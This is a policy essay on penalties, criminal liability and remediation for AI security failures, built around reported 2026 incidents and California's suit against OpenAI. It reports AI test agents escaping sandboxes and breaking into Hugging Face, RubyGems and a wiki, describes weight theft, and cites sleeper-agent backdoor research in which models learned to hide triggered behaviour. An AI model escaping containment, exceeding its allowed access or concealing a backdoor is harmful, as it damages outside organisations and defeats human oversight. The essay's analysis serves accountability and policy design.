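California's penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, bases the fine on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. A developer that ignored its own framework and contributed to a disaster would pay no more than that for the violation, and one that followed a weak framework and lost its model weights would pay nothing. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Illinois has the same rule, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

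New York's legislature originally passed much higher ceilings, of $10 million and $30 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that these were cut to a tenth, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) relays a report that Governor Kathy Hochul had preferred a flat $1 million. Even the old ceilings would have made little difference in the example above, since a 10 per cent chance of paying $30 million has an expected cost of $3 million. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that when Illinois signed its law, Attorney General Kwame Raoul conceded that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called it a beginning.

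As amended, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also states that its penalty section does not stop a developer from arguing that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. A developer whose weights had been stolen would blame the thief, but that should not help it much in a penalty case, because the fines are for the developer's own broken promises and missing reports. The bill also adds a fine of $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement, which is about what a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every minute.

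The EU's ceiling is much higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The hypothetical $500 million fine could be imposed on any developer with more than about $16.7 billion in annual sales. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) limits fines to intentional or negligent conduct, so a developer that took proper care has a defence. It also allows fines for giving the Commission misleading information, which matters when the company holds most of the evidence.

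The Commission has not yet fined anyone under Article 101. It has had the power to do so since 2 August 2026 but describes talks with companies as its "first tool of choice" (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). In its requests for information, it asks, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In November it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, while three civil-society groups urged EU leaders to use every available power, up to fines and removal from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Formal proceedings against both companies could open as early as December, according to Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

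Those proceedings may depend on whether the act applies to the tests. The lawyers in Constantin's report argue that the act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. This is a serious argument for OpenAI, because an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If the Commission loses that argument, Europe's largest AI fine will not apply to the kind of security failure that best fits the accident model.

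Even a strong case could take years. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened several cases against large platforms but issued no fines in the first year. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. Under the AI Act, a developer may also be able to end a case by making binding commitments to reduce a systemic risk. That could improve security sooner than a long case would, but a company that expects to settle this way has less reason to spend money on security beforehand.

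### Deepwater Horizon

The largest industrial example of a fine that grows with the damage is the civil penalty for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil poured from BP's well for 87 days. The penalty depended on how many barrels had reached the water and how careless BP had been.

BP and the government disputed both the size of the spill and how negligent BP had been. The government estimated the spill at about 4.2 million barrels and BP at about 2.45 million. Carl Barbier, the federal judge in the case, put it at 3.19 million. He had already found BP grossly negligent, so the maximum fine was $4,300 a barrel, or about $13.7 billion. Without that finding, the maximum would have been about $10 billion lower, at about $3.5 billion.

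BP then settled with the federal government, five states and local authorities for up to $20.8 billion:

| Part of the civil settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Civil penalty for the spill | $5.5 billion |
| Restoring natural resources, including up to $700 million for damage not yet known | $8.8 billion |
| Economic losses claimed by the five states | $4.9 billion |
| Claims by local governments | up to $1 billion |
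| Lost royalties, the government's costs and other claims | $0.6 billion |

Only about a quarter of the total was a fine. It came to roughly $1,700 a barrel, 40 per cent of the maximum, and BP could pay it over 15 years. Civil penalties usually go to the treasury, but Congress had passed a special law sending 80 per cent of this one to the Gulf region.

In a separate criminal case, BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress, two environmental offences and 11 counts of manslaughter. It agreed to pay $4 billion, of which $1.26 billion was a criminal fine and most of the rest went to conservation and research. The government suspended BP from new federal contracts for about 16 months. Prosecutors charged two of the rig's supervisors with manslaughter but later dropped those charges, and nobody went to prison over the disaster.

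An AI law could easily copy the higher rate for gross negligence, which would require a court to distinguish an ordinary mistake from a reckless one. It would be harder to replace the barrel as the unit for calculating fines. For a containment failure, a law could count the outside organisations an agent entered, or the days before the developer stopped it. For stolen weights, there is nothing useful to count, because a thief needs only one copy and nobody else can see how many more are made from it. A fixed fine for each hazard level, higher for more dangerous models, would be a better substitute.

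### British Airways and Capital One

Fines for lax data security have been much smaller, even where the law allowed large ones. In June 2018 an attacker got into British Airways' network using the login of a cargo-handling company's employee. The connection did not require a second proof of identity. The attacker found an administrator's password stored in plain text, and later altered the airline's website so that it copied customers' card details to another site. The breach may have exposed the data of about 430,000 people. It lasted more than two months and ended only when an outsider alerted the airline.

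In July 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, announced that it intended to fine the airline £183 million, or 1.5 per cent of its turnover. In October 2020 it fined the airline £20 million. Most of the reduction came from a change in how the ICO calculated the fine. The airline had objected that the first figure relied on an unpublished internal procedure tied to turnover, and the ICO stopped using the procedure and started again from £30 million. It then deducted £6 million because the airline had reported promptly, cooperated and improved its security. It took off another £4 million for the pandemic, which had grounded most of the airline's flights and is often given as the reason for the lower fine.

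A law that published its method in advance would be less exposed to that kind of challenge. The £20 million fine may have been large enough to deter. The ICO found that the missing precautions were neither excessively expensive nor technically difficult, and that some were available in software the airline already had. If they would have cost £1 million and the chance of being caught was 10 per cent, a fine just above £10 million would have made skipping them unprofitable. But £20 million was much too low if the fine was meant to reflect the harm to hundreds of thousands of people and most breaches of that sort go unpunished.

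In March 2019 Paige Thompson stole the personal data of about 106 million people in North America from Capital One, an American bank. Thompson, a former employee of the bank's cloud provider, got in through a misconfigured firewall. The bank learned of the theft four months later from a tip. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal banking regulator, fined the bank $80 million, less than 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue.

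The regulator fined the bank for failings that predated Thompson's theft. It said in its order that from about 2015 the bank had moved its systems to the cloud without properly assessing the risks, that its internal auditors had missed many of the weaknesses, and that its board had failed to act on some of those they did report. The regulator could in principle have fined the bank in 2018, which might have prevented the theft, but regulators tend to find such failings after a breach, when they know where to look.

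### What the fine should measure

Turnover indicates what a company can afford but is a poor guide to how dangerous its security failures are. A large advertising business that also trains models would be fined according to its advertising sales. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train a frontier model and have hardly any sales, in which case the EU's ceiling would be €15 million and the main duties in the three state laws would not apply to it. Flat caps ignore what a company can afford, so the richest companies barely notice them. A law could set the maximum fine at the highest of three figures: a share of turnover, a share of what the company spent on developing AI, and a multiple of what it saved by neglecting its security.

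When fines are set per violation, the total depends on how regulators count violations. In 2009 the US workplace regulator proposed $87 million in fines against BP over its Texas City refinery, where an explosion had killed 15 people four years earlier. The maximum for a wilful violation was then $70,000. The regulator reached the total by citing 439 separate wilful violations and charging by the day for 270 hazards that it said BP had failed to fix. BP settled for about $64 million. A $1 million cap per violation would allow much larger total fines if a court treated every test run without monitoring as a separate violation, but the state laws do not say how to count, and courts are usually reluctant to guess at a penalty.

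Daily fines reduce the guesswork and give a company a reason to fix violations quickly. A Senate bill introduced in September by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The maximum fine would be about $14 million for a single violation lasting as long as OpenAI's containment problems, from 26 May to 19 July, and about $91 million for one lasting a year. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine for the year-long violation is at most about $9 million, still well short of the $50 million saved in the example.

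The main choice is whether to punish the lapse itself or only the harm it causes. If two developers run cyberattack tests with monitoring switched off, one model might break into a hospital's computers while the other stays in its sandbox. A fine based on harm would ruin the first developer and miss the second, though both were equally careless. Such a fine may still deter companies that can afford to pay it, since they can't know beforehand whether a lapse will cause harm. But managers tend to dismiss a small chance of a huge fine, and a developer that avoids harm by luck learns nothing from its lapse.

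Punishing a developer after a security failure also invites hindsight bias, which a written security standard is meant to guard against. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) reports an experiment in which volunteers judged whether a city should have paid for extra precautions against a flood. About a quarter of those who judged the decision as the city had faced it would have required the precautions, while 57 per cent of those told that the flood had happened called the city negligent for not taking them. Telling people to ignore hindsight made no significant difference.

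The fairest rule is probably to base the decision to fine on the lapse alone, and to let harm affect only the size of the fine. That rule would punish both developers in the example, but neither if both had met the standard. Harm should affect the size because companies that know they will pay more for a worse outcome have a reason to keep fighting an intrusion after it has begun. The reduced fines for companies that report their own breaches could be applied as a discount on the fine otherwise due.

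### When an AI does what would be a crime

A fine penalizes a company financially for its conduct, and a criminal conviction also publicly condemns that conduct as wrong. If OpenAI employees had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors could have charged them and, in some circumstances, the company. Criminal law is harder to apply to the actual break-in because software agents carried it out.

American courts hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, a doctrine called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). Courts attribute the employee's guilty state of mind to the company. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) explains that this fails for algorithms because they are not employees and have no mental state that the law recognises. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, describe a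 gap where an AI causes harm and nobody can identify a human criminal behind it.

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would close the gap by extending the old doctrine. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) argues that companies answer for their employees because they control them and benefit from their work, and that both reasons apply equally to their algorithms. *Employed Algorithms* (2022) turns this into a test, under which a company that has substantial control over an algorithm and gets substantial benefits from it should be liable for what the algorithm does as if a human employee had done it. Diamantis would let courts infer a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

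This would let prosecutors apply existing hacking statutes to an escaped agent without waiting for Congress to define a new crime. But the Hugging Face intrusion would be an awkward first case. An employee who broke into another company to cheat on an internal exam would probably be acting outside the job and for no benefit to the employer. OpenAI could say the same about its agents if courts treated them exactly like employees. The prosecution would answer that OpenAI had told the agents to practise hacking and left them running for days.

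In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) proposes a new offence instead. Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and former Australian policy adviser, makes three objections to Diamantis. Attribution ignores how good the company's safeguards were, since the company is guilty whenever its agent is. A pattern of conduct may be hard and expensive to prove. And prosecutors would still have to fit an AI's behaviour into crimes written for people.

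Slabe's model is a British offence, in force since September 2025, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The AI version has two elements:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. The prosecution does not have to show that the system knew or intended anything.
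2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Putting it to use inside the company counts as deployment, so unreleased models are covered.

The company escapes conviction if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent its system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm. Slabe calls this a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed, and thinks the company should carry that burden because it holds the evidence.

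This offence would suit the Hugging Face case better than Diamantis's, because a court could examine the unmonitored tests and the decision to resume them without having to settle whether an agent was "employed". The reversed burden of proof is also less radical than it sounds. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, an employer accused of endangering people must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable, and the Court of Appeal upheld that rule in 2002. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) that a state may make defendants prove a defence, as long as the prosecution proves every element of the crime.

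The harm threshold is the weak point. Slabe says the Hugging Face agents' conduct was "criminal in substance", but a threshold high enough to keep minor incidents out of the criminal courts might also exclude that case, since the harm was mostly the work of repairing systems. A careless developer that caused little harm by luck would again escape punishment. British safety law avoids this problem by punishing exposure to risk. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum for letting the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease grow in its cooling towers, although the prosecution had not shown that anyone fell ill. An AI offence could likewise cover a developer that recklessly ran a dangerous model in an unsafe sandbox, with heavier penalties if the model escaped.

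Neither proposal was written for stolen weights. Under Slabe's wording, a prosecutor might argue that a thief's copy is still a system the defendant developed and deployed, and that poor security was a failure to take reasonable precautions. But the prosecutor would have to show that the stolen copy did the harm, which requires the same evidence that will often be missing in a civil claim. A criminal charge for wilfully ignoring a known security duty would be easier to prove. Slabe notes that Congress has already made it a crime for a bank to wilfully neglect its anti-money-laundering programme, the failing behind TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024.

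### Holding managers responsible

A company cannot go to prison, and its shareholders may pay a fine long after the managers who caused it have left. American law has one unusually strict way of holding those managers liable. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the head of a small drug company in Buffalo was convicted of shipping mislabelled and adulterated drugs, although nobody showed that he knew about the shipments. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four because he had a responsible share in the business that broke the law.

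*United States v. Park* (1975) extended the idea to a far larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He asked his staff to deal with the problem and they told him they were doing so, but a second inspection found rodents still getting at the food. Park was fined $250. The Supreme Court held that an officer is guilty if his position gave him the power to prevent or correct the violation and he failed to use it, but has a defence if he was "powerless" to prevent it.

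The doctrine would suit some AI security failures quite well. Like Acme, OpenAI had an early warning, and staff thought they had dealt with the problem. Under *Park*, an executive with the authority to keep the tests shut down could not have escaped liability by saying that nobody had explained what the message board meant, so executives would no longer benefit from not asking. The doctrine might also drive good people out of security jobs, because the head of security at a frontier developer has to stop determined opponents, a much harder task than Acme's task of controlling rats.

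Workplace manslaughter laws carry much heavier penalties but require more proof. Slabe led the introduction of Australian offences under which employers can be fined tens of millions and their officers imprisoned for up to 25 years when negligence kills someone at work. Britain's corporate manslaughter act of 2007 applies only to organisations and requires a gross failure in which senior management played a substantial part. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, explains that under Canada's criminal code a company's negligence depends on whether the responsible senior officers departed markedly from proper care. Any of these laws could matter if a containment failure shut down a hospital, but none would have applied at Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt.

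The prosecution of Don Blankenship offers a better pattern for failures that have not yet killed anyone. He was chief executive of the company that owned the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. Prosecutors did not charge him with the deaths. A jury convicted him of conspiring to break mine-safety rules wilfully, a crime that does not depend on an accident happening, and he served a year in prison.

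The second involves computers and no crime. Britain's financial regulators require banks to name the senior manager responsible for each important function. After a botched computer migration at TSB locked customers out of their accounts in 2018, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, about £82,000 for failing to make sure that a key supplier was ready. Regulators could likewise require a frontier developer to name the person who approves each dangerous test. That person would know beforehand what they were responsible for, which Park arguably did not.

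### Convicting a company that took care

Some supporters of tougher law would drop the defence of reasonable precautions. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes criminal liability for companies however careful they were, arguing that this would make them spend more on safeguards. Whoever deploys a model would be liable, even if the model is someone else's and openly available.

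Slabe rejects this for serious offences, with good reason. A conviction condemns a company only if people believe it did something wrong. If a court convicts a developer that could prove it did everything right, later convictions will carry less condemnation, even for reckless developers. Such convictions would also discourage careful companies from doing useful work, because they could take no further precautions to avoid being convicted. Slabe points out that American courts have mostly limited strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties, and presume that fault is required where the punishment and stigma are severe.

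*Park* survives that objection mainly because the fine was $250. In 2016 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a harsher punishment, three months in prison each for Jack and Peter DeCoster. They ran an Iowa egg company and had pleaded guilty as responsible officers after a salmonella outbreak sickened thousands of people. One judge in the majority upheld the sentences on the understanding that the DeCosters had been negligent, and the dissenting judge thought the prison terms unconstitutional without proof of a guilty mind. These opinions suggest that American judges are uneasy about imprisoning people for their position alone, even in a food poisoning case.

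A conviction can harm a company much more than the sentence does. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. A frontier developer that sells to governments and hospitals could lose many of its customers as soon as it was convicted. Prosecutors know this, and usually settle with large companies instead of taking them to trial. An offence without a fault requirement would give prosecutors more power in those negotiations, and a careful developer might plead guilty to something it could not have prevented.

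Strict liability is easier to defend for simple duties, as Slabe accepts. If a developer misses a 72-hour reporting deadline, a regulator can impose a fixed fine without having to prove anyone's state of mind. The same could apply to running a cyberattack test without the required monitoring. Prosecutors could then reserve criminal charges for companies and managers who knew of a serious danger, or deliberately avoided finding out, and carried on.

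## Cleaning up and re-securing after a breach

A fine does not disable stolen passwords or close the hole in the sandbox. Someone still has to undo or limit the harm, which is called remediation, and repair the security that failed. Industrial law usually gives both jobs to the operator. At the most dangerous plants, the operator also has a re-securing duty, which means proving that the repair works before restarting.

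### What can be restored

| Damage | What someone can restore | What they can only watch for | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Control of the accounts | Another way in that the intruder left behind | The secrecy of whatever the credentials opened |
| Altered models or data | An earlier clean version, if there is one | Planted behaviour that a rare trigger sets off | The work done since that version |
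| Exposed customer data | Passwords and card numbers | Fraud and blackmail | The privacy of names, birth dates and conversations |
| Harmed outside systems | Servers, websites and code | Tampered code that users have already installed | The time of the people who do the repairs |
| Copied weights | The security of the original | Signs that someone is running the copy | Control over who uses the model |

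A company can cancel a stolen password in seconds, but it has to find every credential that was stolen. In October 2023 hackers broke into Okta, which manages logins for other companies, and obtained credentials belonging to Cloudflare, an internet-security firm. Cloudflare replaced nearly all of them but overlooked four that it wrongly thought were unused. In November an intruder used those four to reach its internal documents and source code. Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials and sent equipment from a new data centre in São Paulo back to the manufacturers for inspection, although it had found no sign that the intruder had got in there.

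*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the state's allegation that agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. A company in that position must assume that the intruder knows all of them. It also has to shut the intruder out before it issues new ones, or the intruder will collect those too.

A developer can check a model file for tampering by computing a short code from its contents and comparing it with one recorded earlier. If the codes differ, the developer can restore a clean copy. Tampered training data are much harder to deal with, because the model has already learned from them. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove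 the behaviour, and one method taught some models to hide it better. A developer that finds poisoned data may therefore have to retrain from a point before the data went in, which for a frontier model could mean repeating months of work.

After a data leak, people can replace a bank card but not a date of birth. Whoever took the transcripts of Notion customers' AI chats can publish them at any time. The company that lost the data can warn the people affected, pay for fraud monitoring, and delete data it had no reason to keep, so that the next intruder finds less.

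When a developer's agents damage someone else's systems, the repairs fall first on people who had nothing to do with the test. RubyGems, which distributes code for the Ruby programming language, closed to new users from 12 to 16 May 2026, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). California says OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages there in May and June and made about 17,000 edits to DseWiki, the German wiki. Wikis keep old versions of their pages, so editors can reverse a bad edit once they find it. Deleting a harmful package is less effective because the package stays on every machine where it is already installed.

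The developer can greatly speed up this work because its logs show what its agents did. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. A remediation law should also make the developer give each victim the relevant logs, because a victim working alone can see only what happened on its own systems.

### What to do about copied weights

A developer cannot recover a stolen copy of its model, but it can use its own copy to find out what the model does well. The American security firm FireEye set a good precedent in December 2020, when it announced that hackers, apparently working for a state, had stolen the software it used to test its clients' defences. The same day, it published more than 300 ways to detect the stolen tools, along with a list of the software flaws they exploited, so that other companies could fix those flaws first.

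The National Security Agency's experience was less encouraging. It lost control of EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers, and reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. An anonymous group published the method in April, and in May criminals or spies used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Many of the victims had not installed the fix.

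A model can attempt far more than a fixed set of tools can, so no developer could list everything to look out for. But the developer could use its own copy to search widely used software for flaws and report them to the companies that can fix them, ideally before the thief searched the same software. If tests showed that the model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the developer could tell firms that sell synthetic DNA, so they could check their orders more strictly. It could also warn banks if the model was good at imitating customers. The developer can do all of this without knowing who the thief is.

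A developer can trace a stolen copy if the thief lets other people use it. In January 2024 a compressed model called Miqu appeared online, and users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model from Mistral, a French developer. Within days, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it, and said the copy carried a watermark. If a thief runs the model privately, the developer has no answers to compare. A cloud company might notice an unfamiliar customer running something very large, but a state that steals a model can run it on its own computers.

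The duty to watch for a stolen copy could end once the public can download a model just as capable.

### Making the polluter pay

Congress passed Superfund, the best-known American clean-up law, in 1980 after buried chemicals seeped into homes at Love Canal in New York State. If a release of hazardous substances may pose an imminent and substantial danger, the Environmental Protection Agency can order those responsible to clean it up. It can also do the work itself and sue them for the cost.

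A company that defies an order without good reason risks a penalty of more than $70,000 a day, plus up to three times what the agency spends doing the work itself. The company generally cannot challenge the order in court until the agency tries to enforce it. Most companies therefore do the work first and argue about the money later. The same sequence would suit a security breach, because litigating first would give an intruder more time to use what was stolen.

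Superfund liability is strict and covers the site's present owner, whoever owned it at the time of the dumping, and companies that sent waste there. If a court cannot separate their contributions, it can make any one of them pay the whole bill and leave that party to pursue the others. A rule like this would have solved the problem at Pirbright, where nobody could prove which laboratory had leaked the virus, and it would mean a victim of Anthropic's misconfigured tests did not have to choose between Anthropic and its partner.

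A company has a defence if its waste was released solely by a stranger or an act of war. To use the stranger defence, the company must prove that it took due care and guarded against what the stranger could foreseeably do. Employees and contractors generally don't count as strangers. The same rule would excuse a careful AI developer whose weights were stolen by an outside hacker, but not one whose own engineer or supplier took them. Lawyers would dispute whether espionage by a foreign state counts as an act of war, so a new statute ought to say that it doesn't.

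Some Superfund sites are too contaminated to clean fully. Where waste stays in the ground, the agency must check at least every five years that the remedy still protects people. A law on stolen weights could similarly require a review every few months of what the stolen copy could do and who needed a warning.

### Orders to stop

Since 1975, British safety inspectors have been able to serve a prohibition notice on a business, ordering it to stop an activity, if they believe the activity carries a risk of serious personal injury. They can do this even if nobody has been hurt and the business has broken no rule. The notice can take effect at once, and ignoring it is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The business can appeal to a tribunal, but the notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it.

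Inspectors sometimes make mistakes. In 2013 they served a notice on Chevron because the stairs and gratings leading to the helicopter deck of one of its North Sea platforms looked dangerously corroded. Chevron then had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that a tribunal could rely on such later evidence to cancel a notice. This seems a sensible balance for AI too. An inspector could stop a cyberattack test because of a worrying alert, and the developer could get the notice cancelled by showing that the sandbox had held. The grounds for a notice would have to extend beyond personal injury, or they would not have covered anything that happened at Hugging Face.

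A prohibition notice deals with one activity, but nuclear regulators can keep a whole plant shut until they are satisfied. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a special panel to oversee the plant and drew up a checklist for restarting it. As well as having the lid replaced, the commission wanted to know why managers had missed or tolerated the signs of a leak for years, and it did not let the reactor start again until March 2004. The owner, FirstEnergy, then had to bring in outsiders every year for five years to assess its operations, engineering, handling of known problems and safety culture.

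The commission fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. Repairs and replacement electricity cost around $600 million, so the shutdown was by far the larger penalty.

Japan has used the same power over a security lapse that harmed nobody. In September 2020 an employee at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room, and inspectors later learned that intruder detectors had been out of order. In April 2021 the regulator banned the owner, Tokyo Electric, from loading fuel into the reactors, although no attacker had come near the plant. It lifted the ban in December 2023. The ban is probably the closest precedent for ordering an AI developer to stop work because of poor security.

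### Equifax and the twenty-year order

No American regulator has a comparable power over ordinary computer security. The FTC instead supervises companies for years after a breach, usually under orders they accept to settle the case.

In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. They got in through a flaw in widely used software that Equifax had not fixed, though an update had been available for two months. An expired certificate had stopped Equifax from inspecting the encrypted traffic that carried the data out. In 2020 American prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, so installing the update could have blocked a state operation.

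In July 2019, Equifax settled with the FTC, another federal agency and most states for at least $575 million, much of which went to consumers. The order also requires Equifax to run a security programme for 20 years, with a named person in charge, a yearly risk assessment and regular tests of its safeguards. Its board must certify every year that the company is complying. An outside assessor must examine the programme every two years, and the FTC can approve or reject the assessor each time. The assessor must take its own samples, interview staff and state the evidence for its conclusions. The order is this detailed partly because the FTC had lost the LabMD case the year before, when its order was too vague.

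The value of an outside assessment depends on the assessor, and a paid assessor can miss a company's most serious failure. Facebook had been under a similar privacy order since 2012, and the accounting firm PwC assessed it every two years. In 2017 PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the order, which shows that violations can lead to large penalties.

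An FTC order also lets the company keep operating while it fixes the problem. That is reasonable for a credit bureau, since shutting it down would stop people from getting mortgages. A developer that wants to repeat a dangerous test has a much weaker case for continuing before it fixes the problem.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked a San Francisco court for several measures that a regulator with these powers could have ordered itself, in a case against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint's title page cites two general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53, the state's AI safety statute.

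A public nuisance interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. The California Attorney General argues that OpenAI's tests threaten any computer connected to the internet. The state says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing and put them in an environment with known kinds of weakness. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

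The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's claim under this law relies on what OpenAI told people. The company had described secure sandboxes and robust monitoring, but the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing when the evidence showed that its safeguards were too weak.

Besides the one at Hugging Face, Stanciuc lists alleged incidents at RubyGems, DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, and says that agents took data from Australian government websites and accessed employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. It served a subpoena at the end of September and says it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports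 the complaint that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and abate the nuisance, which means ending the continuing danger at its own expense. Xinhua reports that the state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the return of any money or property improperly obtained, and the surrender of profits from the violations.

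The penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counts, two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack counts, they would owe $88 million. Misleading statements can produce much larger totals, because courts may count how often the public received them. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 communications. Counting OpenAI's statements to its users in a similar way could produce a penalty larger than any available under SB 53. Surrendering profits may matter less than it sounds, since an unreleased model has no sales and the state would have to connect the unsafe tests to products that are sold.

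OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the attorney general. He has a point about the other labs, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside companies, but that isn't much of a defence, because another company's breaches don't excuse OpenAI's.

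*California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on 22 November. No court has ruled on them. In June, the Florida Attorney General had also asked a court to make OpenAI abate a public nuisance. That suit is about ChatGPT and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

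### What abatement has meant

In most of the older nuisance cases, the defendant could simply run the activity differently. Early in the twentieth century, fumes from copper smelters in Tennessee were killing forests and crops across the border in Georgia. Georgia sued, and in 1915 the Supreme Court limited how much sulphur one of the companies could release each day and appointed a scientist from Vanderbilt University to inspect the works.

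California courts later applied nuisance law to a hazardous product sold decades earlier. In 2000 Santa Clara County sued companies that had made lead paint, which damages children's brains, and other local governments joined the suit. In 2014 a judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to put $1.15 billion into a fund for finding and removing lead hazards in homes. An appeals court upheld their liability in 2017 because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing the danger, but it limited the order to houses built before 1951, which cut the amount to $409 million. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. The money was for removing the hazard, not for compensating children already poisoned.

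Courts in other states have refused to go that far. Rhode Island's highest court threw out a similar lead-paint verdict in 2008, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it caused harm. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law does not cover the sale of a lawful product.

OpenAI's tests are more like the smelters than the paint, because the company decides when to run them and could stop them tomorrow. The Rhode Island objection therefore does not help it. A judge could order offline testing and appoint an inspector, as the Supreme Court did for the smelters in 1915. The state's case is weaker on whether the danger continues, because OpenAI can argue that it has already fixed the problem.

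The paint case is more relevant to stolen weights. California's courts ask whether a defendant helped create the hazard, even if it no longer controls it. If a judge found that a careless developer had helped create the hazard, the judge could order it to pay for warnings and software repairs. That would stretch the precedent, because the paint companies chose to sell their product, whereas the developer's weights were stolen. The paint case also took 19 years, and someone has to act on a stolen model within days.

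### What OpenAI did without an order

Before California sued, OpenAI exchanged information with Hugging Face about the stolen credentials and said it was isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

On 18 August OpenAI also said it was slowing model development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the company's safety framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

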